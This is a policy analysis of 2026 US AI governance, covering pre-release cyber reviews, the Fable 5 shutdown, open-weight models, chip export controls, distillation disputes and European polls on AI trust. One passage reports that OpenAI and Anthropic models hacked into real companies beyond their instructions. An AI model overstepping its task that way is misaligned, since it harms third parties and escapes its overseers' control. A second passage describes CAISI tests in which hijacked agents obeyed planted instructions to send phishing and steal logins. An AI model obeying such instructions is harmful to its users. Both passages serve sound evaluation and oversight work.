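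Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the ceremony. He cited America's lead over China and told reporters that he did not like what he saw in the text. Two days earlier, Vice President Vance had said that Trump wanted to win the race against all other countries, but that the administration also wanted "to make sure that we're protecting people". Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised a Democratic-led Senate committee, attributed the reversal to competing factions in the administration. She thought testing the most capable models was reasonable but agreed that a slow review could harm innovation.

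Trump signed a similar order 12 days later. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The final order added the commerce secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult. It also gave the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the draft, although some in the industry had wanted 14. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* mentions the industry's argument that the longer period would slow product releases.

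Concern about China may therefore have shortened the review but did not prevent it. Developers had their own reasons to want a shorter review, and the public evidence does not show which influence mattered more. The shorter review would preserve at most two months of America's lead.

### The order of 2 June

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) opens by attributing America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It then sets out a voluntary review in four steps:

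1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets that threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Developers can ask the government about a model that they are still building.
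3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power and banking systems, against attack.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although they are often described as a wait before public release. The public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days.

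These provisions may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence or any other required permission to develop or release a model. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without existing authority from Congress or a new law. The rest of the order mostly concerns defence against hackers. It directs agencies to strengthen their own systems, creates a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws, and prioritises prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

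The order and the repealed reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order differ in what they require and in what officials get to see.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Obligation** | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| **Which models** | Initially, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Those that meet a threshold on classified cyber tests |
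| **What the developer provides** | Reports on its training plans, security measures and safety tests | Access to the model itself |
| **Who is in charge** | The Commerce Department | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with the NSA director deciding which models qualify |

Biden's order placed a stronger legal duty on developers, but Trump's could produce better evidence, because officials can test a model themselves instead of relying on its developer's report. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, compare Trump's scheme to the voluntary testing commitments that Biden secured from developers in 2023, but with a focus on cybersecurity and national security. They warn that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial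 Intelligence* (2026) identifies possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to reveal the risks.

### Fable leaves the market

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government stopped relying on companies to volunteer and the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos but more safeguards, and Anthropic had released it to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

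Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the concern to a report from Amazon. It also cites an official who said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

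Anthropic promised to let the government test future frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Before the shutdown, nobody had agreed on when a flaw justifies withdrawing a model, and a shared scale could help settle that.

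OpenAI's next release also changed. On 26 June the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials approved a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the Anthropic case acted as a threat to other developers and made the scheme "voluntary" in name only. The think tank leans left, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded that the government had in effect created a system of involuntary approval before release. OpenAI might have cooperated anyway, because it had been giving models to government testers since 2024, but it had not planned to delay its public launch.

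The legal basis for the shutdown was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country and named no such use. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. But Fable's users receive answers without seeing the model's parameters or code, so it is doubtful that the technology has been "released". The government could argue that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, but the same rules exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it. A lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June.

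In the government's defence, officials were dealing with an apparent jailbreak in a powerful hacking tool that was already on sale. An export order takes effect at once, while Congress may need months or years to pass a law. Transformer agrees that companies should not be the only ones deciding which risks society bears, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done the same. Both object to how the government acted. It had no agreed test for when a model was too dangerous, so developers could not know in advance what would satisfy it. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic" and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

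### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around its 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August the White House presented it to companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

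The White House did not publish the document, so most of what is known about it comes from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that the document covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly (*Scoop*, 2026). Reviewers would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model shows officials what the public will use, but it leaves the developer little time to fix a serious problem and does not address risks from the company's internal use of the model.

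The framework excludes open-weight models. This is a large gap, because a check before release is most useful when the developer can't take the model back. A supporter of the exclusion could answer that a voluntary American review of open models would burden American developers without stopping Chinese ones such as Moonshot.

The public does not know which companies, if any, have submitted models under the finished framework. OpenAI worked with the government on GPT-5.6 before the framework existed, and Google provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July.

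Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who studies China and technology, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern such an important technology. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A smaller company may therefore not know whether the framework applies to it, while its larger competitors have already discussed it with officials. The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign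 governments.

In an analysis for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner warns that a president could secretly let one political party use a new model before an election and deny it to the other. That danger is hypothetical, and Conner gives no example of it happening. His proposed remedy, which would be useful under any president, is for Congress to give the government temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to public disclosure and court review.

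### What a security review can miss

Officials worried about national security tend to look for abilities that an enemy could use. CAISI's list of cyber, biological and chemical dangers follows that approach. The June order is narrower, because only cyber ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify under the order's text. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements, and the framework's broader reference to national security risks might cover it.

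Loss of control is harder to fit into this kind of review. The Center for American Progress cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which divides risks into deliberate misuse, malfunctions such as loss of control, and wider effects on society such as mass job losses. Biden's order had listed the ability to evade human control as a feature of a dangerous model. The Congressional Research Service describes the June order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety towards AI security.

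A hacking test shows whether a model can break into a computer when asked, but loss of control also depends on whether it would do so without being asked. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into the company Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models. The order's cyber tests could have shown that such models could do this, but testers would have needed to watch the models work on long tasks to see whether they would overstep their instructions.

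On 5 June Trump signed a separate memorandum requiring AI systems used for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. Military users may demand better control even if they have no interest in AI safety more broadly, because a commander cannot use a weapon that doesn't follow orders. But the memorandum covers systems that the government adopts, not the AI that most people will use.

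Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to benefit from the government's tests. Officials have good reasons to classify some of these tests. A detailed hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass a test they had seen. Neither reason justifies hiding which companies must deal with which office, or how officials decide that a review is over. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency either, so the security agencies did not introduce the secrecy. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence about AI instead of trust in institutions.

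These reviews cover almost none of the other harms AI can cause. A model could pass every cyber and weapons test and still produce deepfakes, mislead a patient or form a harmful relationship with a child. Those dangers helped persuade Republican senators to protect state AI laws in 2025, and a federal security review does not replace such laws.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

National security can also be a reason to remove a developer's own limits. After Anthropic refused earlier in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". From February, the two sides fought over the designation in federal court.

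The Pentagon can argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military uses lawful tools. A supplier that could forbid certain uses during a war would also be a weakness. Anthropic can argue that it knows better than its customers where its models are unreliable, and that a private company may choose what work it does. Calling the company a security risk does not settle this disagreement. If the Pentagon only wanted a supplier that would accept its terms, it could have bought from someone else. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. Because American companies compete with each other, one that insists on limits risks losing business to another.

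The dispute also makes the Fable shutdown harder to interpret. The Pentagon had objected that Anthropic restricted its models too much, and in June the Commerce Department objected that Fable's restrictions were too easy to get around. These positions are easier to reconcile if the government wants to decide for itself who uses powerful models and for what purpose than if it wants to make the models safer. Transformer could not tell whether officials had acted out of concern about the jailbreak or dislike of the company. The early return of Mythos is some evidence that the concern was real. In late June, before lifting the controls, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use the model, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to punish Anthropic.

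## How does rivalry decide who gets models and chips?

The White House left open-weight models out of its August 2026 review framework, and American policy encourages developers to publish them. The government also limits China's access to advanced chips and accuses Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. Officials defend all three policies as ways to stay ahead of China, and the policies affect one another. A Chinese developer that can't buy enough chips has more reason to distil American models, and can then publish the result for anyone, including American companies, to download.

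### Open weights

Publishing a model's parameters gives them to China's army and intelligence services along with everyone else, and the developer can never take them back. But if American companies keep their models closed, developers around the world may build on Chinese ones instead.

President Biden's 2023 executive order asked for a study of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, looked at how much these models added to what people could already do with closed models and other technology. It reported in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them. It did not rule out later restrictions, and advised the government to watch for new dangers and be ready to act. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced export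 controls on model parameters, but only for certain advanced closed models.

The Trump administration promoted open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, arguing that they had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and academic research. The plan let developers decide whether to release their models. DeepSeek had published R1 six months earlier, and downloads of its models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent that year.

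By late 2026 Congress was worried about how many Americans used Chinese models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on a seven-month investigation, which drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies of all sizes were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American systems. The committees compared this to American carriers buying network equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The carriers kept buying it after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

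The comparison only partly fits. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to send any data to China, and the developer can't switch the model off. The committees have better reason to worry about future versions. Some new Chinese licences require big business users to agree separate terms with the developer, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreigners' use of China's best models. An American company could keep using the old version, but it might have to pay for the next one or spend months replacing the model.

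The committees found no American open-weight model that competes on price and performance, so they want the United States to build one. That would reduce dependence on China, but it would not make open models harder to misuse. The report warns that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu (Z.ai), and an equally capable American open model would have the same weakness.

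In September 2026 an American developer reported that the Zhipu model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. The claim came from a competitor, but the government's standards institute, NIST, also called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The committees conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. But five months is nearly as long as six, and the bigger change is that a model five months behind the frontier can now do serious damage.

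Open weights also help people who study AI safety. Researchers can run an open model as often as they like, examine its internal workings and publish what they find without asking the developer. With a closed model, they usually see only its answers and must follow the developer's terms. But most developers of open-weight models keep their training data secret. The committees also warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

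### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The AI Action Plan also directed the government's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate Chinese frontier models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

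The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in the material an AI agent reads so that it abandons the user's task. Agents built on the updated R1, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common technique for getting around safeguards. The updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of them and the American models with 8 per cent. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

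Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the study as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". A reader could reasonably object that a competitor's government ran the evaluation. CAISI's instructions include securing American leadership in AI, and it used some private benchmarks that outsiders could not check. Test conditions also differed between the models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded parameters rather than the company's own service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models, whose developers can add filters that a downloaded model lacks. But the American group also included gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and many businesses use a downloaded copy.

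The choice of tests can't easily explain the difference between 94 and 8 per cent, and other researchers can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat the experiment. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on most tests. CAISI also found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, and that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it.

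The 2025 study is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek's models that year had weak safeguards. But it does little to support Lutnick's broader conclusion that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, because security varies between Chinese developers and a developer can improve it.

### From the first chip controls to the H200

Chips are easier to withhold than open models, which anyone can download. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and at first its default was to refuse. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) justifies the controls on the grounds that foreign adversaries wanted the chips to develop AI that would strengthen their armed forces. The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology. Otherwise they would miss most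 of Nvidia's best chips, which are made in Taiwan.

BIS defines a controlled chip mainly by its performance, so manufacturers can design new chips that stay just under the limit. Nvidia designed the H20 this way for Chinese customers, but the U.S. government blocked its export too in April 2025. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo explains that the chip was useful for inference, which means running a trained model. Supporters of tighter controls cared about inference because reasoning models and AI agents need a lot of it.

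The Biden administration also worried about Chinese companies getting American chips through other countries. In January 2025, its AI Diffusion rule created a worldwide licensing system with three tiers. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, remained shut out. Industry and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally repeal most of it, including the control on closed models' parameters, until November 2026. For those eighteen months, companies were unsure which parts still applied.

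In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese buyers. The administration negotiated a 25 per cent share of the revenue. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the change official in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) and began judging applications case by case. The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) says BIS approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for buyers including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies tied to the Chinese military, which is hard to reconcile with the original reason for the controls. BIS also cleared H200 sales to New Matrix, a company whose registered address was empty.

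### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS restricted this in November 2026 by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries.

BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 carries out about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a large job across several sites. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to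 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned companies.

The rule covers the sale of chips to a data centre, not the rental of chips already there. However, existing data centres that serve large Chinese customers must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly. The Senate had not passed it by early December.

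The rule's history also shows that rivalry with China does not always produce tighter controls. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the new rule themselves, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledges in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". John Moolenaar, who chairs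 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would protect "America's lead in the AI race".

### Do chip controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power limits how good a model a developer can build, so a shortage of chips holds China back while America moves ahead. Chinese companies' use of smuggled chips and remote access suggests that the shortage is real. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip that preceded the H200), or roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that Chinese companies get a quarter of their computing power through remote access.

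The two estimates may not be strictly comparable, but they can be roughly combined. If a quarter of Chinese computing power is rented abroad and a third of the rest is smuggled, about half comes through these two routes. The controls evidently leak a great deal, but China still depends heavily on American hardware, so closing the leaks could slow it considerably.

Critics reply that the controls encourage China to build its own chips, after which America will have nothing left to withhold. Triolo also blames the controls for disruption that has cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars they could have spent on research, and notes that China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. Huawei is trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain in China, and one Chinese company has already used 50,000 Huawei chips to train a very large model. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that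 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports evidence for the critics' argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was "probably many years behind".

The weak demand for H200s is a problem for both supporters and critics of the export controls. It suggests that China is willing to give up better chips now to become self-reliant, as the critics predicted. But the critics also expected sales to keep China dependent on American technology, which can't happen if China doesn't buy the chips. Beijing may distrust American supplies because of earlier bans, in which case lifting one ban would not quickly restore confidence. China also wanted its own advanced chips years before 2022, so the controls may have sped up a policy it would have followed anyway.

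The approvals could still matter a great deal if Chinese companies used them. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100 equivalents in 2025. If all 900,000 approved chips were H200s, which have about the same processing speed as H100s, they would increase that total by nearly half.

So far the controls seem to give American developers some extra time, since Chinese developers are still short of chips and behind the leading American developers. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how American developers use that time. The controls don't require them to use any of it for testing, and in September 2026 Trump refused to slow development down.

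The controls can also make Chinese AI harder to observe. An operator that rents out chips can identify its customers and cut them off, and the November rule requires overseas data centres to identify customers from embargoed countries. American authorities cannot track or cut off users of smuggled or Huawei chips in this way. Triolo adds that efforts to contain China have blocked progress on shared safety rules and made American developers more secretive, so that even allied governments cannot tell how close those developers are to AGI. Developers also keep secrets for commercial reasons, so export controls probably explain only part of this change.

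### The distillation dispute

Distillation lets Chinese developers benefit from American computing power without having the chips. The developer reuses answers from a stronger "teacher" model to train a weaker "student". AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one example from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

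Training a model on another model's answers is legal and common in both America and China, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing systems. Lawfare reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of generating 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries.

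On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies acknowledged distillation is a normal technique but called these campaigns "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". They said the companies hid the origin of their requests by spreading them across many accounts and intermediaries. The following details come from CyberScoop and Stan (2026), *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

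| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges from mid-2025, with 18 American models as sources for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Extraction of models' reasoning and of data for reinforcement learning |
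| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Billions of tokens, or word fragments, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The Chinese foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). But at private talks in Chengdu in July, according to an American official quoted by Reuters, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they promised nothing specific.

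The private answer fits the evidence better. In published papers, Chinese researchers have described using American models, so the practice is hardly in doubt. But those papers do not prove that the six companies used fraudulent accounts. That claim rests mainly on the American companies' records and on the government's intelligence, which outsiders can't examine.

### How much does copying explain?

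An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Each account suits its own side, since the first lets American companies blame theft for the competition they face and the second gives Chinese companies credit for their own work.

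The amount of copied material is small compared with what a model learns from in its basic training. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even if each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 5,000 tokens, they would total about half of one per cent of that. Distillation therefore can't replace basic training, which still needs a great deal of computing power. It can matter much more in later training, when a developer uses relatively few good examples to teach a model to reason, write code or act as an agent.

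Distillation also makes Chinese models look cheaper to develop. The American agencies point out that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training a model left out what the company spent to get data from other models. The figure convinced many people in 2025 that frontier AI had become cheap.

Bessent went further and said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. This doesn't follow, because a company can learn from a leading model's answers and also make its own discoveries, as Chinese developers have done. The Shanghai researchers did warn that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthrough.

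If copying American models were the main reason for China's progress, Chinese models should fall further behind when American companies crack down on it. They did fall further behind in the autumn of 2026, but chip shortages and strong new American models could also explain that. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one with answers from American models and one without, and compare the results. Chinese companies could do this and may already have done it privately.

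### What a copied model leaves behind

If a developer trains a student model only on the teacher's answers about coding, the student may learn to code without learning when to refuse a dangerous request. The agencies list Anthropic's Fable 5, which had extra safeguards against misuse, among Kimi K3's sources. British and American testers found in July that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write cyberattacks, so if the allegation is true, Fable 5's safeguards did not carry over well.

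The White House has described the loss of safeguards mainly in political terms. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned in April of copied models losing the guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". A copied model that helps with cyberattacks is a more serious danger, especially if its developer publishes the parameters. In a memo quoted by the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, Kratsios also wrote that there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" that come from malicious copying. Yet anyone can download and inspect these models, which outsiders cannot do with the American models they were allegedly copied from.

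Defences against distillation can make American models harder to study. When OpenAI released o1, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Outside researchers lost a useful way to check how the model reached its answers. Companies also look for accounts that send large numbers of similar questions, but a safety researcher might test a model the same way. Developers could reduce this problem by giving approved researchers separate access, but they would then be choosing who may examine their work.

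Kratsios's memo proposed that the government warn companies about distillation campaigns, help them coordinate their defences, and look for ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. Lawfare doubted that this would deter Chinese laboratories. Withholding the strongest models from the public would be a surer defence, since nobody can distil a model they can't query. But it would also leave independent researchers with older and weaker models to study.

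## How do Europe and other allies weigh American and Chinese AI?

AI developers in most of America's allies trail the American and Chinese leaders, so these countries have to decide whose AI to rely on, and for what. They saw one danger of relying on American AI in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, including those in allied countries.

Europeans mostly have different worries about American AI than about Chinese AI. Some of these worries are about safety, meaning what an AI system might do or help someone do. More are about power, meaning who controls the system and can use that control against Europeans.

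| Fear | Whose AI | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services depend on a few foreign suppliers | American | Power |
| Washington cuts off a service | American | Power, with safety consequences if hospitals or cyber defenders rely on the service |
| American law reaches data stored in Europe | American | Power |
| Weak regulation lets companies release dangerous models | American | Safety |
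| The Chinese state spies on users | Chinese | Power |
| Models censor their answers to suit the Communist Party | Chinese | Power |
| AI helps the Chinese state watch its critics | Chinese | Power |
| China's army gets better weapons | Chinese | Power, and safety if the weapons are unreliable |

Fears about American and Chinese access to data have a similar legal basis. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored on a European server. China's intelligence law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations to help the state's intelligence work. An important difference is that an American company can challenge a demand in an independent court, but in both cases the decision is made outside Europe.

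Of the fears in the table, only weak regulation is mainly about safety, and it applies to Chinese AI too. CAISI found DeepSeek's safeguards weak in 2025, and American models broke into the systems of real organisations in 2026. A European who cared only about safety would have reason to be wary of both countries' models.

### What the polls asked

Three large polls show how the public sees the two countries, but they asked about different things. Cluster17's *Pan-European Pulse* (2026) reports an online survey that the French polling firm ran for Politico between 13 and 21 March 2026, with 6,698 respondents in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Poland and Belgium. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives the answers about governments from early 2025 surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries and, separately, of Americans. Dahlkamp's *People around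 the world see a winner on AI* (2026), published by Politico on 15 June 2026, covers a report for which the London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries.

| Poll | What people judged | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster17 | Primarily a threat to Europe | 36 per cent | 29 per cent |
| Cluster17 | Primarily a competitor or a threat | 60 per cent | 75 per cent |
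| Cluster17 | Distrust of the country's technology companies with personal data | 84 per cent | 93 per cent |
| Pew Research Center | Trust in the country to regulate AI effectively (median of 25 countries) | 37 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Public First | Trust in the country's AI models minus distrust | +16 points | −8 points |

Many more Europeans gave China an unfriendly label, either "competitor" or "threat", than gave America one. The first row seems to show that they fear America more, but Cluster17 made people choose a single label for each country from "close ally", "partner", "competitor" and "threat". A person who thought China was both a rival and a danger could pick only one, and 46 per cent picked "competitor".

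The timing also matters, because the United States and Israel were at war with Iran in March 2026, and 66 per cent of the same respondents disapproved of the military operation. *One in five Europeans sees the US as a 'threat'* (Dell'Anna) describes a YouTrend poll from the early days of the war, in which about 20 per cent of people in six large European countries considered the US a "major threat". YouTrend polled Britain instead of Belgium and worded its question differently. In both polls, more people called America a threat than called China one, but the size of that share depends heavily on the question.

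Neither poll's question about threats mentioned AI, and people can distrust a country without objecting to its AI. Of the six nationalities Cluster17 polled, the Spanish were the most likely to call America a threat (51 per cent) and the most optimistic about AI (63 per cent expected more benefits than risks). The French were less likely to call America a threat (37 per cent), but only 36 per cent expected more benefits than risks from AI.

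Cluster17's question about personal data is more relevant to AI, since people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves, but the term "technology companies" also covers phones, shops and social media. The contrast is sharper for strong distrust, with 69 per cent distrusting Chinese companies "a lot" and 51 per cent American ones. Respondents trusted European companies most, but only 51 per cent did so.

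Pew asked directly about trust to regulate AI effectively, and the EU ranked first, trusted by 53 per cent of people in the median country. Germans and the Dutch trusted it most, at around 70 per cent, while only about 40 per cent of Greeks and Italians did. The answers reflected what people thought of each power in general. In Turkey, for example, 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. Few respondents can have compared American and Chinese AI laws, so much of this trust probably reflects how they feel about the country.

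Public First asked which country leads in AI and, separately, whose models people trust. More people named China as the leader than the United States in 11 of the 15 countries, including Britain, France and Canada. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports that at least 40 per cent named China in those three allied countries, so the "clear majority" that The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes in each of the 11 seems too strong. The public's impression also differs from most measurements, which put the best American models months ahead.

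Thinking that China leads did not make people trust its models. Respondents trusted models from their own country most, and Japan had the highest net score, at +22. The Next Web reports that 19 per cent of people outside the United States said they did not trust an American model, far below the 84 per cent in Cluster17's poll who distrusted American companies with their data. Public First's sample included India, Nigeria and Brazil, which explains some of the difference. People may also trust a model's answers but worry about what its owner does with their questions.

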